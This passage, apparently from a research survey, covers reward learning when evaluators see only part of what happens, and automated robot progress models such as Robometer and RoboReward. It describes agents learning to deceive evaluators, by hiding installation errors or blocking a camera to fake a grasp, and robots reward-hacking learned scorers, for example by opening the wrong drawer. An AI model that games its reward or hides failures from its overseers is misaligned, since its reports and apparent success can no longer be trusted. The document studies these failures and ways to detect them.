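Say the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, failure costs 1, and a successful installation with a verbose log costs the evaluator 1 in annoyance. The results depend on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that silence means success:

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if the evaluator trusts silence 90% | Apparent value if the evaluator trusts silence 10% |
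|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If the evaluator's trust is above 30%, the agent learns to skip the installation, and below that it learns to produce logs that nobody wants. The quiet installation doesn't look best at any level of trust, because it sometimes leaves an error message, while skipping the installation always leaves a silent log.

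An evaluator's suspicion can also push an agent to attempt work it shouldn't. In the second example, the agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. It can discard CUDA's error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden one subtracts 6. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent should try it and leave any errors visible. In training, it learns to hide them unless the evaluator is at least 83% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA conceals a failure.

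Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% suspicious values the resulting silent log at −4.4, while openly attempting the installation has an average value of −2.5. The agent therefore learns to run an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding one. Making the evaluator less suspicious doesn't help, because attempting the installation with errors hidden always looks better on average than stopping. A failure leaves the same log as stopping, and a success leaves a better one.

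Lang and his coauthors trained simulated agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator while varying the evaluator's beliefs and the penalties. The point at which agents began to hide errors matched the theory exactly, and the results for verbose logs matched it in all but four cases. The environments were tiny and no people took part, so the experiments don't show how often real evaluators cause these failures.

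### Telling the evaluator how the agent behaves

One remedy for an outdated belief is to update it. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for an evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and how its environment works, and who reasons perfectly. They call this case unrealistic, and such an evaluator wouldn't need to watch the agent at all. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) adds that a person can keep well-calibrated beliefs about an assistant that is still learning, even one that hides information. This requires knowing how the environment works, the assistant's starting policy and the rule by which that policy changes.

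Calibration alone wouldn't teach the robot to grasp. An evaluator who learns that the robot now blocks the camera would lower the value of the image from 0.95 to 0. But a real grasp produces the same image, so it would also earn 0. The robot would have no reason to keep blocking the camera or to start grasping the ball.

No value for that image makes the honest policy score highest. If the image scores higher than other images, blocking scores best because it produces the image more often. If it scores lower, the best-scoring policy keeps the robot's hand away from the ball. If all images score the same, every policy ties. Lang and his coauthors construct a case with the same structure, in which no way of choosing between observations gets the evaluator the best policy. J_obs can equal J only if the belief changes with each policy under comparison, and a reward attached to the image can't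 change that way.

### Showing the evaluator more

The white lines worked because they made real and false grasps look different. Another way to tell them apart is to check after the robot has moved out of the way. In *QT-Opt* (2018), which trained a robot to pick objects out of a bin, the robot moved its arm out of the camera's view after each attempt. The camera took a picture, the robot tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin, and the camera took a second picture. If the pictures differed by more than a set threshold, the attempt counted as a success.

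This check also made mistakes. The researchers reviewed 28 recorded failures from a model that succeeded in 96% of attempts, and found that three were actually successes. The check could miss small objects. Such errors withhold reward for a successful grasp, which is safer than rewarding an empty hand. But the researchers reviewed only recorded failures, so the figures don't measure how often an empty hand passed.

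More cameras help if the evaluator has a rule for handling conflicting views. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a system that scores a robot's progress, uses a front view and a view from each wrist. Its instructions give the wrist views priority in judging whether a grasp is sound, and a failure visible in any one view overrides the others. If the evidence is inconclusive, progress counts as unchanged. Under that rule, a robot can't raise its score merely by blocking every view. It could still benefit from dropping an object out of sight, because its score would stay the same instead of falling, at least until a camera showed the object again.

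The rule also depends on the evaluator noticing that the evidence is inconclusive. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested 27 automated evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed from up to three cameras and labeled for whether each view was enough to judge the task. None of the evaluators signaled when the decisive view was missing. A camera-based progress model used to train a robot may therefore score a blocked view as confidently as a clear one.

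A record that a coding agent can't edit, such as a separate log of every command and error, serves the same purpose as another camera. The agent's statement that it has finished is much weaker evidence. The theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You* doesn't cover such statements, because it assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment.

Longer logs take more time to read and understand. Engineers also can't simply penalize an agent for withholding information. Emmons and his coauthors prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user must sometimes choose an action that shows the user less. One reason is that a person may make more mistakes when shown every detail. The quiet NumPy installation is a simple case where less output is better.

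When collecting complete evidence every time would take too many resources, engineers can collect it for a random sample. Lang and his coauthors suggest looking for the best mix of full evaluations and less demanding partial ones. In the grasping example, suppose a side camera shows whether the grasp is real in some tries, and the robot can't tell which. The honest policy still scores 0.57, while the blocking policy scores 0.855 only in unchecked tries. The engineers would have to check more than a third of all tries for the honest policy to score higher. They could check just 5% if they deducted about 5.6 points for each false grasp they caught, but the same penalty would apply to the honest policy's occasional false grasps.

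### Working back from what the evaluator believed

Engineers could instead leave the evidence as it is and interpret the feedback differently. If an evaluator praises the hand in front of the ball because they think it has grasped the ball, we can infer that grasping is good. Given the evaluator's belief, an algorithm could credit grasping instead of placing the hand in front of the ball.

Lang and his coauthors asked how much such an algorithm could learn, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. It can recover the true return only up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity:

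$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

Here G̃ is any return function that fits the evaluator's choices. The matrix **B** contains the evaluator's beliefs, and **Γ** turns rewards for individual states into returns for whole trajectories. G′ can be any change to the return that comes from changing state rewards and averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. The evaluator would make the same choices with or without that change, so no algorithm can detect it from the choices alone.

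In the grasping example, the feedback shows that the image is worth 0.95. If r is the value of a real grasp and f the value of a false one, the algorithm knows only that

$$0.95\,r + 0.05\,f = 0.95$$

The solution r = 1 and f = 0 is correct. Another solution is r = 0 and f = 19, under which the robot should block the camera as often as it can. More comparisons of the same images can't distinguish these solutions, but a side view that clearly shows a gap between the hand and the ball can. The evaluator would value that view at 0, which fixes f at 0 and r at 1.

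The evaluator's choices contain enough information to determine the true return in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard error messages. From those choices, an algorithm can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success. It could therefore give a huge reward to success with error messages discarded, and the agent would learn to discard them.

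The researchers tried the method in four versions of these examples. Standard training failed in all four. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted remaining ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth version, the agent kept hiding errors. The researchers also constructed a case where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than standard training does.

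The paper proves that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Specifying the beliefs at all is harder, because they differ from person to person and nobody looking at a log assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces those histories with features, such as whether the ball is in the hand. Each feature has a value to the evaluator, and an observation looks good to the extent that the evaluator believes valuable features are present. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about all the available observations, in combination, cover every mix of features that can occur. In the grasping example, the front and side views together achieve this.

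Engineers don't have a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré show that a substitute list is enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true one could, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose taking the substitute from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, in the hope that human concepts can be translated into them. The proposal is preliminary, and their paper does not test it experimentally.

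Even a correct return function is useful only if the training system can determine which trajectory took place. A simulator stores the positions of the hand and the ball, so the system can reward real grasps once it has learned that people want them. A reward model for a physical robot may have only the camera image that misled the evaluator, so it could value grasps correctly and still be unable to detect whether one has happened.

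## How are people's judgments of a robot's progress automated?

Cabi and colleagues had about 7 million time steps of robot video for one set of tasks with colored objects. An annotator rating 300 frames a minute would have needed almost 400 hours to rate it all, and would have had to start again for every new task. People therefore rate a small share of the video, and engineers train a progress model to predict how people would have rated the rest. The model can also score old recordings of other tasks, so a fixed amount of annotation per task is enough to score the whole archive.

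### From labels to scores

The labels can be direct scores, such as RoboArena's 0 to 100 ratings, or reward sketches, which give a number for every frame. Because annotators disagree about the scale, Cabi's team turned most of each sketch into rules about order. If an annotator scores two frames more than 0.2 apart, training requires the model's scores to differ by at least 0.1 in the same direction. For example, if the annotator gives two frames 0.3 and 0.6 and the model gives them 0.50 and 0.55, the model's gap is 0.05 too small, so training pushes its scores apart. An annotator who drew 0.2 and 0.45 would have caused the same correction. A second rule, with ten times the weight, gives scores from different videos a common reference point by pushing frames that the annotator marked as successful above 0.9 and all others below 0.7.

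Annotators can also mark where each subtask starts and ends and leave the numbers to a formula. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, did this for folding T-shirts. They first calculated the average share of a video that each subtask takes, $\bar{\alpha}_k$ for subtask k. A frame at time t, inside a subtask that runs from $s_k$ to $e_k$, then gets the label

$$y_t = \bar{\alpha}_1 + \dots + \bar{\alpha}_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k\,\frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}$$

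If flattening the shirt takes half of an average video and folding it takes 40%, a flat shirt is labeled 0.5 in every video, however long the flattening took. Halfway through the folding, the label is 0.7.

Comparisons also work as labels. They suit failed attempts, where people can't easily say whether a robot that knocked over the ball had completed 20% or 30% of the task.

Engineers also choose the model's input. A single image is quick to process but leaves out everything that happened earlier. A run of recent frames adds some history, and a full video adds all of it, though a model that needs the full video can't score an attempt in progress. Other models compare images from before and after an action. Nearly all models also receive a description of the goal, as a written instruction or a picture of the finished task.

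The model may output a score for the current state, a signed change between two states, or a ranking. A signed change is easy to use as a reward, but adding up the changes to get total progress also adds up their errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that overrates every change by 0.005 is off by 1 after 200 steps. Rankings are easier to learn, but engineers have to convert them into numbers before a robot can train on them.

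### Elapsed time as a substitute for progress

The cheapest way to label progress uses no human annotators. A program labels each frame in a video of a successful demonstration with the elapsed time divided by the total length, t/T, so the labels rise from near 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. It can label a million videos within hours.

This works if the robot advances steadily. Suppose instead that a person steering the robot grasps the ball, pauses, drops it, picks it up again and puts it in the box. The last column uses the earlier ratings of 0 for a ball on the table, 0.4 for a ball in the gripper and 1 for a ball in the box:

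| Time | What the video shows | Elapsed-time label | Rating of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | The gripper closes on the ball | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 s | The gripper has held the ball without moving | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 s | The ball is back on the table | 0.5 | 0 |
| 14 s | The gripper holds the ball again | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 20 s | The ball is in the box | 1 | 1 |

An elapsed-time label always rises at the same rate, so it can't represent waiting, lost progress or recovery. The label doubles while the robot waits, and it is higher after the robot drops the ball than when the robot first held it. The second grasp only returns the robot to where it was at 4 seconds, but the label is 0.5 higher.

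The labels also conflict between videos. Chen and colleagues found that labeling by elapsed time could give the same flattened shirt any value from 0.2 to 0.8. And someone has to check that the demonstrations succeeded. About 15% of the human demonstrations in Cabi and colleagues' data ended with the task unfinished, and labeling by elapsed time would have given their last frames a 1.

Marked subtasks fix much of this, but within each subtask the label still tracks elapsed time. Chen and colleagues also left out videos with serious mistakes, so their model had no real examples of lost progress. They made artificial ones by playing parts of a demonstration backwards, with falling labels. Training on these reversed clips slightly increased the model's error on demonstrations, but it correctly classified the outcomes of 35 of 36 real robot attempts, compared with 30 without the clips.

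Reversed video is an imperfect substitute for video of a real mistake. Played backwards, a video of a robot grasping a ball shows the gripper setting the ball down gently, which doesn't look like a ball slipping out and rolling away.

### Two general-purpose models

A model built on marked subtasks needs new annotations for every task. *SARM2* (2026) describes a choice between accurate models that need these annotations and general models that are too coarse for long tasks. RoboReward and Robometer are two of the general models. Both are vision-language models, which take images and text as input, adapted to judge robots.

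Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to rate an attempt once it has ended, on this scale:

| Score | State of the scene at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small change that falls well short |
| 3 | Good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement missing |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

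They chose five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale. Most of the videos came from a public collection of successful demonstrations, so nearly everything would have scored 5. To create failures, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, and used an automated check to discard doubtful examples. Adding the human-scored attempts from RoboArena brought the training set to 45,072 examples.

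For the test, people verified the scores of 2,831 attempts. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.665 levels on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model tested. RoboReward's accuracy varied a lot between data sources, with an average error of 1.39 levels on videos of a two-armed robot.

The artificial failures seem to explain much of the result. Removing them from the smaller model's training raised its error on the whole test from 0.845 to 1.450. But most of the test examples were made in the same way. On the RoboArena attempts, where robots had failed on their own, the error hardly changed (0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without). It is therefore unclear how much relabeled successes teach a model about real failures.

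Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used over a million videos covering 21 types of robot. Their model learns three things together, and training minimizes the sum of the three errors:

- how far the task has advanced at each frame
- whether the task has succeeded
- which of two videos shows the better attempt

The progress labels for successful demonstrations are t/T. The comparisons cover cases that those labels don't. Some pair a successful video with a failed one for the same instruction, so the model can learn from failures that nobody has scored. Others pair a normal clip with a partly reversed one, or a video that matches the instruction with one of a different task. The mismatched video gets a progress label of 0 throughout. The researchers could generate all of these without asking people for new judgments.

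Robometer was tested on 976 videos that none of the compared models had trained on, collected at three institutions. Within successful videos, its scores correlated with elapsed time at 0.94. A second test measured how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The score is the number of pairs ranked in the right order minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Robometer scored 0.64, which means it ranked about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

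Removing parts of the training shows what the comparisons contributed:

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed-time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Failed attempts added as well | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking score doubled while the correlation with time stayed almost the same. A team that tested its model only on successful videos would have seen no reason to add failures.

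### Why long tasks need a memory

Suppose a robot has to put two balls in a box with high sides, and the second ball arrives only after the first has gone in. The sides hide the first ball, so the two grasps look the same. If each ball counts for half the task, progress is 0.2 at the first grasp and 0.7 at the second. A model that scores one image at a time must give both grasps the same score, so its average error on them is at least 0.25, however large or well trained it is.

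The whole video contains the missing fact, but a model still has to extract it. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 tasks where progress depends on earlier events, with 120 annotated attempts and 552 subtasks in all. In one task, the robot moves blocks to a mat and then returns each to its original place. In another, it presses the same button eight times, and a typical mistake was to give every press the same score. The five progress models tested, including Robometer, had average errors of 16 to 31 points out of 100. Even models that received the full history made these mistakes.

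The researchers then replaced the instruction for the whole task with one for the current subtask, including any facts needed from earlier in the task. The errors fell by 77 to 82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points. They conclude that the models can judge progress but lose track of which subtask the robot is on.

That conclusion needs some caution, because people had written the context by hand, marked where each subtask began and ended, and placed each estimate at the correct starting value. An attempt had 4.6 subtasks on average, so each covered about 22 points. If progress within each subtask was steady, someone who knew the current subtask and always guessed its midpoint would be off by only about 5 points. When each model instead started a subtask from its own estimate at the end of the previous one, the errors fell by 7 to 70%, with a 55% fall for Robometer.

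Zhang and colleagues also automated the context, using two vision-language models. One describes the current step for Robometer to score, and the other checks whether the step is finished before the system moves on. This reduced Robometer's average error from 25.4 to 9.3 points without retraining. The procedure took 115 seconds per attempt, or 40 seconds when several attempts ran in parallel, which is slow for a robot that needs a reward many times a second.

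### Scoring videos played backwards

*Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced LOOM, a test set of 300 videos with 19,618 labeled frames. The labels give credit for actions, and each type of action has a fixed weight based on how long it usually takes. An action that achieves its effect earns full credit, and an attempt that only engages the object earns temporary half credit. If the robot knocks over a block it placed earlier, it loses the credit for placing it.

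For LOOM, people checked the timing of subtasks and actions in every video, but a formula computed the scores. A model that does well on LOOM therefore matches one explicit rule for scoring progress, which may differ from the percentages people would give.

The researchers had the models score each video forwards and backwards. If a model mostly tracks elapsed time, its scores rise in both directions, even though the backward video shows the robot undoing its work. They compared the scores with the labels in both directions and combined the two correlations into one number, which is zero if the model gets either direction wrong. They also gave the models subtask boundaries from Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are the results for the 129 videos with several subtasks:

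| Model | Forwards | Backwards | Combined | Combined, with subtask boundaries | Correct on whether the task was finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 51% |
| VLAC-CUT | 0.80 | −0.65 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 71% |
| RynnValue | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 26% |
| NimCritic | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 93% |

VLAC-CUT looks good on forward videos, but its scores also tend to rise on backward ones. The boundaries raised the combined score of every model tested except the two versions of VLAC-Critic. This largely supports the finding that progress models lose track of where they are in a task. Part of the gain comes from how the system combines subtasks, since each completed one adds to the total. NimCritic also had an advantage, because Xu and colleagues built it themselves and trained it on labels that follow LOOM's rule.

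### Labels for mistakes and recovery

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) marked the frames where a robot or its operator made a real mistake, rather than reversing successful videos. Their 3,156 recordings cover moving parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and 263 include a mistake. The progress label falls during each mistake, then rises to reach the correct value at the end of the stage.

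The label never falls faster than it was rising before the mistake. In the bottle task, mistakes lasted 55 frames on average and whole attempts about 580, so if the label was rising at an average pace, a typical mistake lowers it by at most 9 points out of 100. That is a small penalty if the robot has dropped the bottle and must start over.

Wang and colleagues trained both SARM and their own model, REMORA, on these labels. On the bottles, REMORA was off by 3.3 points on average and SARM by 3.5, but SARM was better at ordering the frames. On the parcels, REMORA's lead was larger, with an average error of 1.1 points against SARM's 1.8, but only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake.

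REMORA predicts a probability for each level of progress, keeps a running memory of earlier images, and picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. When the researchers used the median of the predicted distribution instead, the error on the bottles rose to 6.0 points. If a model assigns high probability to both a first grasp at 0.2 and a second at 0.7, a value in between is wrong in either case.

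Every recording ends in success, so the test doesn't show how either model would score a robot that never recovers.

### What the tests measure

A model can put moments in the right order and still get the amount of progress wrong. If the true values are 0, 0.5 and 1 and it gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the order is perfect but the task never appears finished. With subtask boundaries, RynnValue ordered LOOM's frames well, yet it was right only 26% of the time about whether the task was complete. Average error is a better test than ordering of calibration, which is whether a score of 0.7 corresponds to 70% progress.

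Many tests compare a model's scores with the order of the frames, which makes sense only if progress never falls. Wang and colleagues point out that such a test penalizes a model for correctly lowering its score when the robot drops something, so they compared scores with the falling and rising labels instead.

To test whether a model takes the instruction into account, researchers can show it a video of a different task, for which the right score is 0 throughout. VLAC, one of the models in the *ProgressCompass* tests, passed this test perfectly, but it also ended at −63.8 when the instruction matched the video, so its score of 0 doesn't show that it recognized the mismatch. A harder test keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so the work shown is correct but unfinished. Robometer was off by 32.7 points on these videos, compared with 7.3 with the added context, though the researchers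 used only 15 altered examples across all their tests of this kind.

A model may also need a way to indicate that it can't judge. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that a model that always returns a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low. RoboReward can output only a number from 1 to 5, and Robometer has no separate output for missing evidence.

### Why accuracy on recordings is not enough

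Some evidence suggests that a model's accuracy on recorded attempts predicts how useful it will be in training. Lee and colleagues tested models of varying accuracy on three simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the robot's eventual performance. RoboReward was also more accurate on the recorded test than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model designed for robotics, and robots trained on RoboReward's scores succeeded more often on two real tasks.

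But the recordings come from robots that haven't yet trained on the model's scores. Suppose the robot opens the wrong drawer in 10 of 1,000 recorded attempts, and the model gives each of those attempts a 5 instead of a 1. These scoring errors add only 0.04 to the model's average error. But a robot that trains on the model's scores gets full reward for opening the wrong drawer, so it can learn to do this often, even though it happened in only 1% of the recordings.

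*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of blind spot in Robometer. In a drawer-opening task, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. In most of the other failures, the robot had made little progress and the failure was easy to recognize, which kept the overall figure high.

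## What do robots learn when trained on automated progress scores?

Robometer's failure to detect when a robot opens the wrong drawer would hardly matter if the robot opened that drawer as rarely after training as before. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained robots on Robometer's scores and recorded which drawers they opened.

### The drawer experiment

A simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer opening if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Robometer scores each attempt from only eight images and the instruction, but the simulator records the position of every drawer, so the researchers could check each score against what had happened.

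The starting policy had learned by imitating demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run gave it 5,040 practice attempts, with one reward at the end of each. That reward was Robometer's estimate, at the last image, of the probability that the task had succeeded, which Robometer produces alongside its progress score. In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer was really open, as a share of 54 mm. The researchers also trained robots on RoboReward's ratings and on a recipe, published with Robometer, that does use the progress score. They then ran every trained policy through the same 512 test attempts:

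| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer openings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward's rating | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both numbers rose in all five runs that used Robometer's success estimate as the reward. The control's rise of 1.6 points was within the margin of error. The robot, the cabinet and the training method were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the reward.

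The published recipe subtracts 1 point per step, adds the progress score, and stops counting once the success estimate passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer openings but only 73% of successes. It also did so sooner for the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so a robot that opened the wrong drawer was penalized for fewer steps.

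The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot with a matching cabinet, making 120 attempts with each kind of policy. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, the Robometer-trained policies in 24.2% and the control policies in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% with the starting policy to 17.5% with the Robometer-trained policies and 20.0% with the control policies. With so few attempts, the 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer rates between the Robometer-trained and control policies is uncertain (95% interval of about 4 to 25 points). But each of the three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer at least 9 times in 40 attempts, and none of the three control policies did so more than 5 times.

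### Why both usual checks passed

Robometer passed the two checks that engineers usually run on a reward model. It separated successes from failures before training began, and the success rate rose during training.

The standard measure for the first check is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average. The previous section's figures of 85% for all failures and 54% for wrong-drawer openings are AUROCs of 0.850 and 0.539, measured on the starting policy's attempts.

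The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings. The other 352 were ordinary failures, and against these the AUROC was 0.914. So

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Even if every wrong-drawer opening had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Robometer's scores depend on the kind of task but barely on which drawer the instruction names. When the researchers rescored the same images with the instruction "pick up the cup", the average score of successful attempts fell from 0.68 to 0.01. When they changed the instruction to name the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60).

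The second check passed because success did rise, though by less than in the control. A team without a control run would have seen success go from about 17% to 27% and would have had no reason to look further.

### Why near-misses multiply

A simple model of training explains how both outcomes can grow together. Suppose that training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changes and grows as the new behavior becomes less like the old. If $q_i$ is how often outcome i happened before training, $p_i$ how often it happens afterwards and $r_i$ its score, training maximizes

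$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β means strong training. At the best choice of $p$, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't raise the total. That requires $r_i - \beta \ln(p_i/q_i)$ to have the same value for every outcome, and rearranging gives

$$p_i \propto q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

The new frequency is proportional to the old frequency times the exponential of the score divided by β. Here is the calculation with the drawer experiment's starting rates, illustrative scores and β = 0.5:

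| Outcome | Before | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Before × $e^{r/\beta}$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17.2% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.85 | 34% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Fails in some other way | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 41% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.51. Wrong-drawer openings nearly double, even though successes score higher, because they mostly replace ordinary failures, which score 0.2. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average for all attempts, which is 0.38 here.

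Stronger training (lower β) first raises the share of wrong-drawer openings, then lowers it. At β = 0.2, the shares are 54% successes, 35% wrong-drawer openings and 11% other failures. The small gap between the scores for successes (0.80) and wrong-drawer openings (0.75) starts to matter only when other failures have almost disappeared. At β = 0.05, wrong-drawer openings are down to 23%, still well above their starting share.

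If near-misses score above successes, strong training also replaces successes with near-misses. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the robot's movements. In one of those runs, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, wrong-drawer openings rose from 14 to 53 out of 64, while successes fell from 10 to 4. Checking the success rate would have revealed the decline in both runs.

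The researchers also traced where the new near-misses came from by comparing each test attempt before and after training, in five runs from a second starting policy. Of the attempts that had failed in ordinary ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings. Far fewer attempts switched between success and opening the wrong drawer, 45 in one direction and 50 in the other.

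The formula is only an approximation, because it reweights behavior that the starting policy already shows, while training also produces new behavior. The actual training method also limited the size of each update rather than penalizing the total distance from the starting policy. Reweighting the 512 starting attempts by the formula, with β set to match the rise in reward from training, predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer openings. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2, so the formula predicted the direction of both changes but underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer openings.

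### Predicting the harm before training

Since the formula needs only the starting policy's behavior and its scores, Luo and colleagues used it to make predictions on a second task before training. A robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube lying nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so the alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the right cube. The decoy stack's score therefore had to be compared with the score for stacking the right cube, rather than with the average over all attempts.

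Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, called the second position below. With a near-red decoy, this preference was stronger than its preference for the right cube. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks only if a near-red decoy occupied that position:

| Position of the right cube | Decoy | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after |
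|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red in half the attempts, blue in the other half | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first placement, training on true success eliminated the decoy stacks. In the third, the policy chose a single position for both decoys, so the low scores for stacking the blue one outweighed the incentive to stack the near-red one.

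In the second placement, Robometer training raised success to 88%, but the robot may have learned little about color. The correct cube happened to be in the position that Robometer scored higher, so a robot that always took the cube from that position would have done well. Rearranging the cubes before testing would show whether it had learned more than the position.

The same comparison can serve as a routine check. Engineers run the starting policy, label each outcome, score the attempts, and see whether near-misses score higher than the outcomes those near-misses would replace. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

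The check covers only failures that someone has thought to name, and someone must also judge which outcomes compete. The label "wrong drawer" was obvious once the researchers knew about the problem. Watching the highest-scoring attempts would help engineers find failures they hadn't thought of. In one collection of 20,992 drawer attempts, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest had opened the wrong drawer.

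### When success never comes

The drawer policy already succeeded one time in six, so training had real successes to build on, while a robot that starts with random movements has none. In the formula, an outcome with a starting frequency of zero stays at zero whatever its score. Real training can discover new behavior, but a false success may be much easier to discover than a true one.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random movements and using only a model's progress scores as reward. They compared their own progress model, SOLE-R1, with others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025. For each task they plotted perceived success, the average of the highest progress score in each attempt, against true success, the same average calculated from the real reward. Many of the robots trained on GPT-5's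 or Gemini's scores ended with high perceived success and true success near zero. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks with GPT-5, 5 with Gemini and 24 with SOLE-R1.

The team reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. In 42% of the failures with GPT-5, the model had inferred success against the visible evidence, for example by treating a blocked view of an object as a lift. Human evaluators were misled in the same way by the simulated grasp in 2017. Such errors were the main cause of 38% of failures with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a latch releasing, and gave too little reward for the robot to learn from. That wastes training time but doesn't teach the robot a false success. SOLE-R1 is the team's own model, and the team sorted the failures itself, so the exact percentages deserve some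 caution.

SOLE-R1's resistance to reward hacking came partly from its training data, which included simulated demonstrations with random movements inserted to produce real mistakes and recoveries. Reward hacking was substantially more common with a version trained only on successful demonstrations and reversed video. Robots found poses that merely looked close to the goal, such as hovering near the object. The reward design may also have encouraged this, because the reward at every step is the progress score itself.

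In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The only reward was a vision-language model's binary classification of whether the task was complete. The model often classified the task as complete as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero. The arm has to pick up the nut before it can place it, so it would normally receive the false reward before completing the task.

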